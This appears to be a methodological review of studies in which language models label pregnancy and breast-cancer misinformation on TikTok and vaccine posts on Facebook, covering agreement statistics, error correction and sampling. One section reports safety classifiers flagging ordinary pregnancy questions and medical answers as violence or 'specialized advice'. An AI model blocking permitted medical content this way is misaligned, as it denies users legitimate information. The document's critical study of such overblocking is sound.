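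Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, transcribed the speech and on-screen words in each video and described what the video shows. For each video, three clinicians from a team with experience in obstetrics, gynaecology and internal medicine independently highlighted the sentences or paragraphs with medical content in these texts, labelled them for accuracy and harm, and gave reasons. Software then grouped passages with similar wording and took the majority label. The researchers kept a passage only if at least two experts agreed on its label, and they report 409 passages.

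They had first tried using language models to split the transcripts into single facts. Some of the resulting facts were wrong, and many lacked context from earlier sentences. Neither other models nor worked examples in the prompt solved the problem, so the clinicians chose the passages by hand.

The experts spent 5 to 15 minutes on each question, which had six videos. That is 50 seconds to two and a half minutes per video, less than the three minutes the opioid researchers took.

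### Inaccurate but harmless

Balloli and colleagues call health information inaccurate if scientific evidence doesn't support it or if it is not part of standard clinical practice. They call it harmful if it is medically dangerous and has adverse consequences. One of their examples, "You should eat vegetables to make your baby smarter", is inaccurate, but eating vegetables does a pregnant woman no harm. They label a seller's promise that "our fertility cocktail will improve your fertility" both inaccurate and harmful. They don't explain the harm, but someone who relied on the drink might put off seeing a doctor.

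With a single label, researchers must either count both statements or leave out the one about vegetables. The choice affects which topics look worst. Only four of the ten questions whose videos contained the most inaccurate information were also among the ten with the most harmful information.

Whether the experts agreed more about harm or about accuracy depends on how one estimates chance agreement. Randolph's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.81 for harm and 0.75 for accuracy, which implies that pairs of experts gave the same label 90% of the time for harm and 88% for accuracy. But Randolph's kappa assumes that people guessing between two labels would agree half the time, however rare one label is. Estimating chance agreement from the actual mix of labels, as Cohen's kappa does, lowers the values to about 0.65 for harm and 0.71 for accuracy. Both are still far above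 the 0.30 for risk in the cancer study, perhaps because a yes-or-no question is easier than one with three levels, and because the researchers dropped passages on which no two experts agreed.

### Counting passages or counting videos

The prevalence of misinformation depends on the unit.

| | Share of passages | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 69.9% | 59.4% |
| Harmful | 16.2% | 33.3% |

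30% of passages were inaccurate, compared with 41% of videos. A video presumably counts as inaccurate if any of its passages is, so longer videos are more likely to count as inaccurate. If each passage independently had a 30% chance of being inaccurate, 66% of videos with three passages would be inaccurate.

Balloli and colleagues sometimes mix figures for passages with figures for videos. They write in the abstract that nearly 60% of the health information was accurate, but that is the share of videos. They also write that about 40% of the information was inaccurate and that about 75% of this was harmful. If every harmful item was also inaccurate, 54% of inaccurate passages and 82% of inaccurate videos were harmful.

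The number of passages is uncertain too. The paper gives 69.9% and 16.2% to two decimal places, and neither of those more precise figures corresponds to a whole number out of 409. Both fit a total of 585 passages, of which 409 would be accurate. The 409 may count only the accurate passages, but the match could be a coincidence.

These figures describe the first six English-language results for 56 questions, as seen from the United States, so they don't show how common misinformation is in pregnancy videos generally. Within this set, view counts were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.04).

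### Four models, two units

The researchers tested four general models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and MedGemma 27B, a Google model with extra medical training. In the passage test, the model received a passage highlighted by the experts, along with its context, and decided whether it was accurate and whether it was harmful. In the video test, which Balloli and colleagues describe on the project's website, the model received the search question and the full transcript and decided whether the video contained anything inaccurate or harmful.

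The table lists the accuracies. Its last row is the score of a rule that always answers "accurate" or "not harmful", calculated from the prevalence figures above.

| | Inaccuracy, passages | Inaccuracy, videos | Harm, passages | Harm, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 85.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80.3% | 68.4% | 84.7% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2% | 67.7% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
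| Qwen3-14B | 77.2% | 66.9% | 82.5% | 74.4% |
| Same answer every time | 69.9% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 66.7% |

Balloli and colleagues describe a consistent gap of about 15% between passages and videos. For inaccuracy, the three weaker models scored 10 to 13 percentage points lower on videos than on passages, a drop of 13% to 16%. Gemini scored only three points lower.

Part of the gap arises because misinformation is more common among videos than among passages, which also lowers the constant rule's score on videos, by 10 points for inaccuracy and 17 for harm. Gemini made 58% fewer errors than the rule on the accuracy of passages and 61% fewer on the accuracy of videos, so by this measure it did no worse on videos. The three weaker models declined modestly, from 24% to 35% fewer errors than the rule on passages to 19% to 22% fewer on videos. For harm, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 did worse than the rule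 on passages and slightly better on videos.

This comparison assumes that the test videos had the same mix of labels as the videos in the prevalence figures, which may not be true. All eight video scores correspond to whole numbers out of 133, and most don't fit 336, so the test probably used only 133 videos. Balloli and colleagues don't explain which videos they left out. If they excluded videos that the experts disagreed on or in which nobody had highlighted a health claim, the test omitted videos that any researcher labelling a corpus would have to deal with. With 133 videos, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 84.2% is about 77% to 89%.

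All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Balloli and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were not reliable enough to moderate this content on their own.

### Why finding an error is harder than judging one

When a model receives a highlighted passage, clinicians have already found the health claim among the greetings, jokes and personal stories, decided where it begins and ends, and judged that it matters. The model only has to label the claim. With a whole transcript, the model has to do all of these steps for every claim, and one mistake can change the label of the video.

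Small error rates add up over the claims in a video. If a pipeline checks each claim separately and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones, a video with ten accurate claims has a 40% chance of at least one false flag. If one of the ten claims is false and the pipeline catches 80% of false claims, it will flag 87% of such videos. In 7% of all such videos, however, it will flag only accurate claims, and a test that scores whole videos will count these as successes.

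A study of medical notes provides evidence of such lucky answers. In *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical notes, some with an error that the researchers had inserted, and asked whether there was an error and which sentence contained it. On the Chinese notes, GPT-4o's accuracy was 63% in judging whether there was an error but 20.5% in locating it. The gap was much smaller for the Chinese model Doubao 1.5, which scored 75% and 73.5%. As in the pregnancy study, models with medical training were not consistently better than general ones.

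Models also do badly on other kinds of text when nobody tells them where to look for errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, used software to replace correct words and numbers in Japanese newspaper articles with wrong ones. When models had to mark the wrong words, which is a stricter test than giving an article a yes-or-no label, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of only 0.52. The instructions make some difference. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing scientific manuscripts found 12.1% of the known errors after an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the content.

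The clinicians had a similar problem with whole videos. Their average agreement on accuracy was 83% for passages but 68% for whole videos, and on harm it fell from 87% to 76%. The drop on accuracy is larger than any model's. If the 68% is the share of pairs who gave a video the same label, kappa is only about 0.33. Two experts who agree on every passage they are both shown can still disagree about a whole video if only one of them notices its false claim.

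This makes the video labels a less reliable standard than the passage labels. Suppose one clinician notices a subtle error and the other two, reading quickly, miss it. The passage is excluded because only one expert labelled it, and the majority label for the video is presumably "accurate". A model that finds the error is then marked wrong. Some of the models' apparent failures on videos may therefore be cases where most of the experts missed an error.

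### Passages that only one expert would flag

The rule that at least two experts must agree also removes claims on which medical opinion differs. The researchers examined 30 disagreements and found that most concerned how to interpret a statement or what counts as best practice. One expert considered hot baths in pregnancy dangerous because of a higher risk of miscarriage, while another considered them fine. Two experts also used different criteria for diagnosing too little amniotic fluid.

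Adding more experts might not settle such cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how people label sexism in Arabic posts, reviews earlier research in which people still disagreed about the meaning of sentences however many of them did the labelling. As with the cancer posts, leaving out the disputed items probably made the models' scores higher than they would be on everything TikTok users say about pregnancy.

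### Whole transcripts or extracted claims

Extracting the claims from a transcript and labelling them one by one seems sensible because models do better on single claims, but it works only if the extraction is good. Balloli and colleagues tried to automate the extraction and abandoned the attempt.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested the idea on 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about subjects such as cancer treatment and HPV vaccines. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of the videos fake and ten real. A Japanese model with 22 billion parameters labelled each video from its title, description and one of four inputs: the full transcript, a summary, excerpts a search tool had retrieved, or the medical sentences another model had picked out.

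| Input | Accuracy | Fake videos labelled real (of 64) | Real videos labelled fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 90.5% | 1 | 6 |
| Medical sentences | 82.4% | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieved excerpts | 77.0% | 14 | 3 |
| Summary | 54.1% | 32 | 2 |

Wake and colleagues conclude that using the full transcript is safer when a model can process it, and the evidence supports this for finding fake videos. The summaries did especially badly. They contained fewer of the speakers' conversational hedges and a higher proportion of institutional and technical terms, which may have made the videos seem more authoritative. The extracted sentences did better, although the extraction found only 23% of the medical sentences in eight videos that one researcher checked.

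The accuracy with the full transcript is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every video fake would have scored 86.5%. With the full transcript, the model labelled six of the ten real videos fake. When real and fake videos count equally, it scores 0.69, slightly below the 0.73 for medical sentences and the 0.74 for retrieved excerpts. These differences mean little with only ten real videos, but a model that labels most real videos fake would be unsuitable for a corpus of mostly real videos.

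Extra text can also make models less accurate. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, all four open models checked claims less accurately when the prompt included the question and answer each claim came from. The opioid researchers' method of naming one myth per prompt is a good compromise, because the model still does the searching but is told which myth to look for. The method requires a list of known myths, so it can't find new ones.

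A researcher who gives a model whole transcripts should therefore have experts label whole videos for the test, and give them more time than the clinicians had here. Testing the model only on highlighted passages would probably give too high a score. It would also help if both the experts and the model quoted the false statement, because they could otherwise choose the same label based on different sentences.

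### Transcripts from a relative of the best model

The clinicians labelled passages from transcripts that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote. The annotation screen showed the videos next to the transcripts, so the clinicians may have been able to check one against the other. If the model left out a "not", the experts may still have labelled a claim that the speaker never made.

The researchers checked the transcripts of 20 random videos and judged them reliable. Even if they found no errors, a sample of 20 can't rule out serious mistakes in up to 14% of the transcripts, or about 47 of the 336. Transcripts still cover the whole video, whereas *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of breast-cancer searches on TikTok, used a single screenshot per video.

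Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, is the successor of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the transcripts. All four models received the same text, but a third of it was Gemini 2.0 Flash's description of what the video showed, and its successor may interpret that style more easily. Balloli and colleagues instead attribute Gemini's small drop in performance on videos to its strength with long inputs. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because any of the four models can easily process the transcript of a short video. Repeating the test with transcripts from another company's software would show whether the relationship between the two Gemini models matters. Any detail that Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked would be missing for the experts as well as for the models, so no label could reveal the omission.

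### Confidence and model size

The researchers also asked each model how confident it was, because experts could review just the low-confidence answers if the model were well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better on both measures.

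The models were generally well calibrated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma doing best, but good calibration alone doesn't help an expert choose which passages to read. A model that called every passage accurate with 70% confidence would have a calibration error of almost zero, because 69.9% of the passages are accurate, but it would give every passage the same score. Its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. Despite its good calibration, MedGemma mislabelled nearly a third of the videos.

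Balloli and colleagues tested Qwen3 in four sizes, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the scores barely changed with size. They conclude that better training data on reproductive health would help more than a larger model. But the largest version beat the constant rule by only 7 points on the accuracy of passages and did worse than the rule on harm, so all four sizes may have been too weak for the task. The result is weak evidence about models many times larger.

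Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web didn't improve its accuracy either. On 30 test items, it was unchanged or fell by 3 to 4 points, which is about one item.

### Ordinary pregnancy questions that set off a safety filter

Companies that run language models often add a moderation model, a separate classifier that flags violence, self-harm and other prohibited content. If researchers' labelling software includes such a filter, it could block posts before the labelling model processes them. Balloli and colleagues tested three moderation models on the pregnancy questions and transcripts, and then on the same material with the language models' answers added.

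| | Question and transcript flagged | Conversation with answer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 3.57% | 0.1% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 4.2% |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 0% | 0.5% |

The 3.57% is two of the 56 questions. OpenAI's model flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, although the question is about the baby's movements. Llama Guard mostly flagged answers as "specialized advice". Balloli and colleagues point out that nearly all of the answers contained medical information, so a consistent filter would have flagged most of them or none.

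TikTok's own filter also affected the searches. Two of the questions brought up a page about the platform's rules, and a question about weight gain in pregnancy produced a message about body positivity.

The false alarms are rare but concentrated in particular subjects. If the software records a blocked post as "not misinformation", a study will underestimate misinformation on topics whose everyday vocabulary resembles that of violence or self-harm. Researchers should therefore count blocked posts separately and have a person read some of them.

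A filter that seldom raises a false alarm may still miss harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which used benchmarks that include hate speech, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The two models' 0% rates on the pregnancy questions and transcripts also don't mean that the videos were safe to follow, since clinicians found harmful advice in a third of them. The moderation models look for breaches of content rules, and a false claim about a fertility drink may not break any.

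## Breast-cancer searches on TikTok: 9,020 results, 50 checked by hand

Balloli and colleagues typed neutral questions into TikTok, but some people search for phrases like "avoid biopsy breast lump". *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, a July 2026 preprint by Pooriya Jamie and five colleagues, measures how much the kind of search changes the results. All six had also worked on the Reddit cancer study. Their labelling model flagged misinformation in 54.1% of the results when the searcher wanted natural remedies, and in 6.3% when the searcher used clinical language. People labelled 50 of the 9,020 results to check the model.

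### Thirty accounts and 84 searches

The researchers opened 30 new accounts and gave each one a role. Ten accounts searched for medical information ("mammogram vs ultrasound breast lump"), ten for alternative medicine ("breast lump natural remedy") and ten for other people's stories ("breast lump stories from others"). In each group, five accounts posed as a woman who had noticed a symptom and five as a woman in treatment. A language model wrote the queries based on titles of Reddit posts by breast-cancer patients. Each account ran two queries a day for a week, and the five accounts with the same role ran the same 14 queries.

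Each of the 9,020 results is one appearance of a video in a search, so a video that five accounts found counts five times. The model classified 7,199 of the results as about cancer and flagged 1,571 of those (21.8%).

| Kind of search | Flagged, symptom noticed | Flagged, in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative medicine | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Medical information | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other people's stories | 3.8% | 3.2% |

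These percentages cover only the cancer-related results. Searches such as "holistic breast health tips" brought up many general wellness videos, so the 54.1% is a share of just 1,011 cancer-related results. If each of the six groups returned about 1,500 results in all, about 36% of everything these searchers were shown was flagged.

If the 1,011 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 51% to 57% for the 54.1% and from roughly 5% to 8% for the 6.3%. Repeated videos make both intervals too narrow. The researchers accounted for the repeats in a regression that compares odds (the flagged share divided by the unflagged share). The odds for alternative-medicine searches were 17.6 times those for medical searches, with an interval from 8.4 to 37.3. With the medical rate fixed at 6.3%, those limits correspond to alternative-medicine rates of 36% and 71%. The interval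 is wide because the 14 queries differed so much. The model flagged 87 of 94 cancer-related results for "natural ways to reduce breast lump", but none for another alternative-medicine query.

As Jamie and colleagues point out, the searches differ in subject as well as wording. Someone who types "refused chemo breast cancer" is asking for videos about refusing chemotherapy, and TikTok supplies them. The study therefore can't separate the effect of searching for different things from the effect of phrasing the same question differently. The intervals above also don't account for labelling errors.

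### One silent screenshot

GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the results. The researchers' software took five screenshots of each result, and the model received the third, with the comments hidden. It did not receive the search query, so it couldn't flag a video merely because someone had searched for a herbal cure. It had to decide whether the screenshot promoted a specific false, misleading or unsupported claim about cancer that could cause harm, then paraphrase the claim, point to the visible evidence, and choose a type and topic from lists much like those in the Reddit study.

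A screenshot may also capture the creator's description and caption, because TikTok displays them over the picture. *CEVA* (2026) tested a detector of fake news in short videos and found that removing titles, descriptions and on-screen text reduced accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, more than removing any other component. Changing how the detector chose its frames, along with the text derived from them, reduced it by about 3 points.

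But a screenshot has no sound. In *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026), a detector for misinformation in short videos was right 61.2% of the time without the pictures and 59.6% without the audio, so the sound mattered at least as much as the pictures. Findings on the best number of frames conflict. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), GPT-5.5 did best with 64 frames per video. In *BigTokDetect* (2025), a study of TikTok videos that promote an unhealthy obsession with muscle, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.83 with four frames and 0.69 with 32, but the models in that study also received text and audio.

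Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed claims visible only earlier or later in a video. They probably missed more in patients' stories, because patients tend to say their claims aloud, whereas supplement sellers tend to put them in large letters on the screen. The rates of 3.8% and 3.2% for other people's stories may therefore be too low. If the people who labelled the 50 results also worked from the screenshots, they would have missed the same spoken claims, and the check would have counted the model's labels as correct.

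### What 50 labels can show

The human labels and the model's labels compare as follows.

| | Model: misinformation | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: misinformation | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| People: other | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 |

Accuracy is 0.88 and kappa is 0.75, which counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual scale. Sensitivity is 16 of 19, or 0.84, and specificity is 28 of 31, or 0.90.

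When presenting these results, Jamie and colleagues refer to "human labels" but don't say whether the labellers were clinicians or how the team chose the 50 results. The counts suggest that the sample wasn't random. The model flagged 19 of the 50, but a random 50 from the cancer-related results would have contained about eleven flagged ones, with a less than one in a hundred chance of 19 or more. The sample was probably enriched, like the one in the Reddit study.

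With only 50 videos checked by hand, the scores are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.62 to 0.94 for sensitivity, 0.75 to 0.97 for specificity, and about 0.55 to 0.94 for kappa. Based on the specificity interval, the model may wrongly flag between 3% and 25% of harmless videos.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many items people label, and hardly at all on what share of the corpus they make up. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites simulations in which labelling about 1% of a dataset by hand was enough to validate a classifier, provided the human labellers agreed well. In that study 1% was 1,000 posts, but in the TikTok audit it would be 90 results. With the same proportions, the interval for specificity would still run from 0.80 to 0.96.

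### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and a correction for it has existed since Rogan and Gladen published *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A model flags two groups of items: the true cases that it catches and the harmless items that it gets wrong. Therefore

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

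Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the model's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95, the 6.3% flagged in medical searches corrects to (0.063 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 1.5%, and the 54.1% flagged in alternative-medicine searches corrects to (0.541 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 58%. Most of the flags in medical searches would be false. In the alternative-medicine searches, the model would have wrongly flagged about 2% of all results and missed misinformation in about 6%, so the corrected rate is higher than the flagged one.

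The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labelled 2,977 UK police logs and found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After people reviewed a sample and the researchers corrected for the errors, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

The formula depends heavily on good estimates of the error rates. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people in an earlier study. The TikTok check has a similarly small sample for estimating specificity, with 31 harmless results.

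With the audit's own values (0.84 and 0.90), the formula gives an impossible corrected prevalence of −4.5% for medical searches. A specificity of 0.90 means that the model flags about 10% of harmless results, yet it flagged only 6.3% of all the medical ones. Setting the estimate to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it applies the same correction to GPT-5.4's labels, would be a mistake here. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result can mean that the error rates came from items unlike the ones being corrected. The model's specificity on medical searches must be at least about 0.94, or it would have flagged more of them. By the same reasoning, its specificity on the searches for other people's stories must be about 0.97 or higher.

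*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Applied to the TikTok figures, with one set of error rates for all searches, the formula gives 47% to 80% for alternative medicine and 0% to 6% for medical information. These ranges are far apart even with only 50 labels, but they assume that the model errs equally often on both kinds of result. The impossible estimate above is a reason to doubt that assumption.

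### Errors that fall on one kind of search

Errors that are equally common in the groups being compared are called non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that they generally make a difference look smaller than it is. That happened in the comparison above, where the raw rates differ by a factor of 8.6 and the corrected rates, 58% and 1.5%, differ by a factor of about 38.

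Errors that are more common in one group than in another, called differential errors, can distort a comparison in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows this with simulated patients. When a test caught 97.5% of infections among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the ratio that measures the vaccine's effect came out 9% too high. When the two percentages were swapped, it came out 4% too low.

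The list of topics given to the model is a reason to suspect differential errors in the TikTok labels. It includes "Unproven or Alternative Treatments", described as herbs, supplements, diets, fasting and other approaches presented as cancer treatments or substitutes for standard care. A woman might film herself making ginger tea for nausea between chemotherapy sessions and claim nothing about the cancer. Because the screenshot shows a herbal remedy and the word "chemo", the model could still apply that category. Videos like hers turn up mostly in alternative-medicine searches, so these errors would be concentrated there. The instructions do require a specific claim, but models don't always follow such limits. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a model applied codes to more passages than the human-labelled test had predicted, partly because it ignored explicit exclusions,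 such as an instruction not to apply a code where something was "merely mentioned".

All three false flags among the 50 results could be of this kind. If ten of the 31 harmless results came from alternative-medicine searches and all three false flags were among them, the specificity would be 0.70 for those searches and 1.00 for the rest. This table shows how the two rates change under different assumptions.

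| Assumed error rates | Medical information (6.3% flagged) | Alternative medicine (54.1% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 for both | 1.5% | 58% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.97 for both | 3.8% | 59% |
| The audit's sample: 0.84 and 0.90 for both | below zero | 60% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 for medical and 0.70 for alternative | 1.5% | 40% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 1.00 for medical and 0.70 for alternative | 7.0% | 40% |

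The alternative-medicine estimate barely changes if both kinds of search have the same error rates but drops by a third if the rates differ, so Edwards and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines language models grading two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology, the graders were much more reliable for one model's answers than for the other's, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a more accurate labeller distorted a comparison more than a less accurate one because its errors were concentrated in one group.

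### How wrong the model would have to be

The gap between alternative-medicine and medical searches would disappear only if the model flagged about half of all harmless alternative-medicine results. The 50 labels can't rule this out by themselves. If only six of the harmless results in that sample came from alternative-medicine searches, and those six included all three false flags, the specificity for these searches would be 0.50 and the corrected rate about 10%.

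Two larger models that labelled the same screenshots with the same prompt provide better evidence. Both were stricter. On the 50 human-labelled results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini found 13 of the 19 cases of misinformation with no false flags, compared with three false flags for the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 with one false flag. The researchers also compared the models on 386 results. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano flagged about 80 of these and that GPT-5.4-mini also flagged nearly 60 of those.

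Across the whole audit, 84% of the flags came from alternative-medicine searches. If the 386 results had the same mix, and every flag GPT-5.4-mini rejected came from those searches, almost two thirds of the alternative-medicine flags would still stand. The true rate would then be about 35%, several times the medical rate. This calculation assumes two models from one company don't make the same mistakes, but on Reddit a second model repeated 37 of GPT-4o's 40 false flags. Even so, the models would have to share a great many mistakes to bring the alternative-medicine rate down from 54% to 6%.

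Research done by people has had similar results. *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)*, a review of such studies, cites one in which all ten of the most-viewed YouTube videos on cannabis oil and skin cancer contained misinformation. It also cites several studies on more ordinary cancer subjects in which over half of the videos contained misinformation. CURE, a magazine for cancer patients, reports on a researcher who searched TikTok for cancer cures, went through the first 50 posts and concluded that most of the cures were fake.

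### Which findings hold up

The evidence therefore firmly supports the finding that people searching for alternative treatments meet far more misinformation than people searching for clinical information. The 54.1% rate for alternative medicine is very imprecise, because the evidence is compatible with anything from about 35% to 80%. The factor of 8.6 between the two rates isn't reliable. It would be about 6 if every medical flag were correct and the specificity for alternative medicine were 0.70, and it grows without limit as the true medical rate approaches zero.

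Jamie and colleagues also conclude that even medical searches return measurable misinformation, at 6.3% to 7.1%. The labels don't support this, because a specificity of 0.93 would produce those rates from harmless videos alone, and the hand check could not distinguish 0.93 from 0.97. Their most striking example is the query "evidence-based breast cancer recovery", for which the model flagged 15 of 55 cancer-related results. Five accounts typed the query, so the 15 flags could be three videos counted five times each, in which case one mistaken label would count as five.

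For medical searches, the comparison between women with symptoms and women in treatment is too imprecise to show whether TikTok protects them equally. Jamie and colleagues found no difference and call the apparent lack of extra protection during treatment a safety gap, since a patient deciding about chemotherapy has more to lose. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.58 to 2.24. With 6.3% of results flagged for women with symptoms, the rate for women in treatment could be anywhere from 4% to 13%, so TikTok might be protecting treatment searches somewhat better or much worse.

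The people who checked the 50 results judged only whether misinformation was present. Nobody confirmed the model's topic labels, which are the basis for the finding that 72% of the flagged results concern unproven or alternative treatments. That share is also the figure most likely to be distorted by the problem with the ginger tea. Among videos with captured comments, the model found misinformation in the comments of 36% of the flagged ones and 10% of the unflagged ones. The same problem could affect these figures. The model labelled comments and videos separately but used the same definition for both, so it could wrongly flag both a video about herbs and a comment thread about herbs.

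An expert could settle the question about medical searches in two days. The model flagged 249 results outside the alternative-medicine searches, and reading all of them at three minutes each would take about 12 hours, or less if many are the same video. Checking the alternative-medicine rate takes more work. Someone would have to label about 140 harmless results from those searches to know the specificity to within five percentage points if the specificity is near 0.90, and over 300 if it is near 0.70.

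Researchers planning a similar audit could hand-check a separate sample for each kind of search, as *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends for different parts of a text collection. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then focusing the remaining effort on whichever of sensitivity and specificity contributes more to the uncertainty. Specificity contributes more for medical searches, because nearly all the results are harmless, while sensitivity more often does for alternative medicine.

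*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does much of this every day. A model labels a random sample of what users saw, weighted towards suspicious items. People check a subsample drawn the same way, so the measured error rates apply to the items being counted. The team applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the rate of false flags exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the medical searches on TikTok, that threshold would be a false-flag rate of 0.6%. Showing that a model stays below it would require the model to label about 500 harmless results without a false flag.

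## Vaccine posts and health rumours in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese

A model's labelling error rates can differ between languages, as they did between two kinds of search in the TikTok audit. In *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, Aleksandric, Dangal and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to label 12,395 English and 1,123 Spanish Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines from public pages and groups linked to Tarrant County, Texas. They wanted to know which kinds of post were associated with higher vaccination rates, particularly among the county's Hispanic residents.

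### Facebook posts in Tarrant County

The team first labelled 200 random posts in each language by hand. Two people labelled the English posts, one with a background in computer science and the other in statistics. Three people labelled the Spanish posts, and the majority decided each label. Only one of these annotators had a background in public health.

The annotators had already disagreed about which Spanish posts were about COVID-19 vaccines. Their kappa was 0.76 for the English posts but only 0.14 for the Spanish ones, mainly because one annotator included job advertisements that required vaccination. The group discussed these advertisements and excluded them.

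Excluding irrelevant posts, the samples contained 185 English and 189 Spanish posts. The annotators found no misinformation in either language, but four English posts and one Spanish post debunked a false claim. GPT-4 classified each post as misinformation, debunking or neither, with 93% accuracy in both languages. Labelling every post "neither" would have been 98% accurate in English and 99% in Spanish. GPT-4 made about 13 errors in each language. At most four of the English errors and one of the Spanish errors could have been on debunking posts, so the rest must be false alarms. Because the samples contained no misinformation, they could not be used to measure GPT-4's sensitivity to it.

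Aleksandric and colleagues realised that accuracy could be misleading when categories were this unbalanced, so after GPT-4 had labelled the corpus, a single annotator checked 25 posts with each label and 25 without it. For misinformation, GPT-4's labels were correct for 37 of 50 English posts (an accuracy of 0.74) and 35 of 50 Spanish posts (0.70), a difference too small to show that it was worse in Spanish.

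The hand-labelled samples suggest that less than 2% of the posts contained misinformation, so nearly all of the 25 unflagged posts in each language were probably labelled correctly. If so, the 13 English and 15 Spanish errors were all among the flagged posts, and precision was about 48% in English and 40% in Spanish. With only 25 flagged posts in each language, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 30% to 67% for English and 23% to 59% for Spanish.

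GPT-4 flagged 493 English posts (4.0%) and 58 Spanish posts (5.2%). If the precision estimates are right, about 1.9% of English posts and 2.1% of Spanish posts actually contained misinformation, so the difference between the languages nearly disappears. The evidence for an increase over time in Spanish is also weak. The flagged share rose from 4.5% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2022, but the 2022 figure is based on 14 flagged posts, of which perhaps six were flagged correctly.

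Labelling the posts with GPT-4 cost $1,146, or about 8 cents a post for all 16 variables. It took about 12 days because the team could send only ten requests a minute.

### Rumours from Chinese fact-checking sites

Researchers working in Chinese have mostly tested models on single claims that others had already checked. In an early example, *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Generated Large Language Models*, Luo, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 a set of 20 health rumours and ten true statements from China's official platform for refuting internet rumours. Both models recognised all 20 rumours. ERNIE Bot also accepted all ten true statements, while GPT-4 accepted seven. GPT-4 labelled as a rumour the statement that people who drink milk regularly can still lack vitamin D, although its explanation included the point that milk alone might not be enough.

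The perfect scores on rumours are partly due to lenient marking. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it raised doubts that they considered reasonable. A model that cast doubt on every statement would do well on rumours under that rule, and GPT-4's errors were all on true statements.

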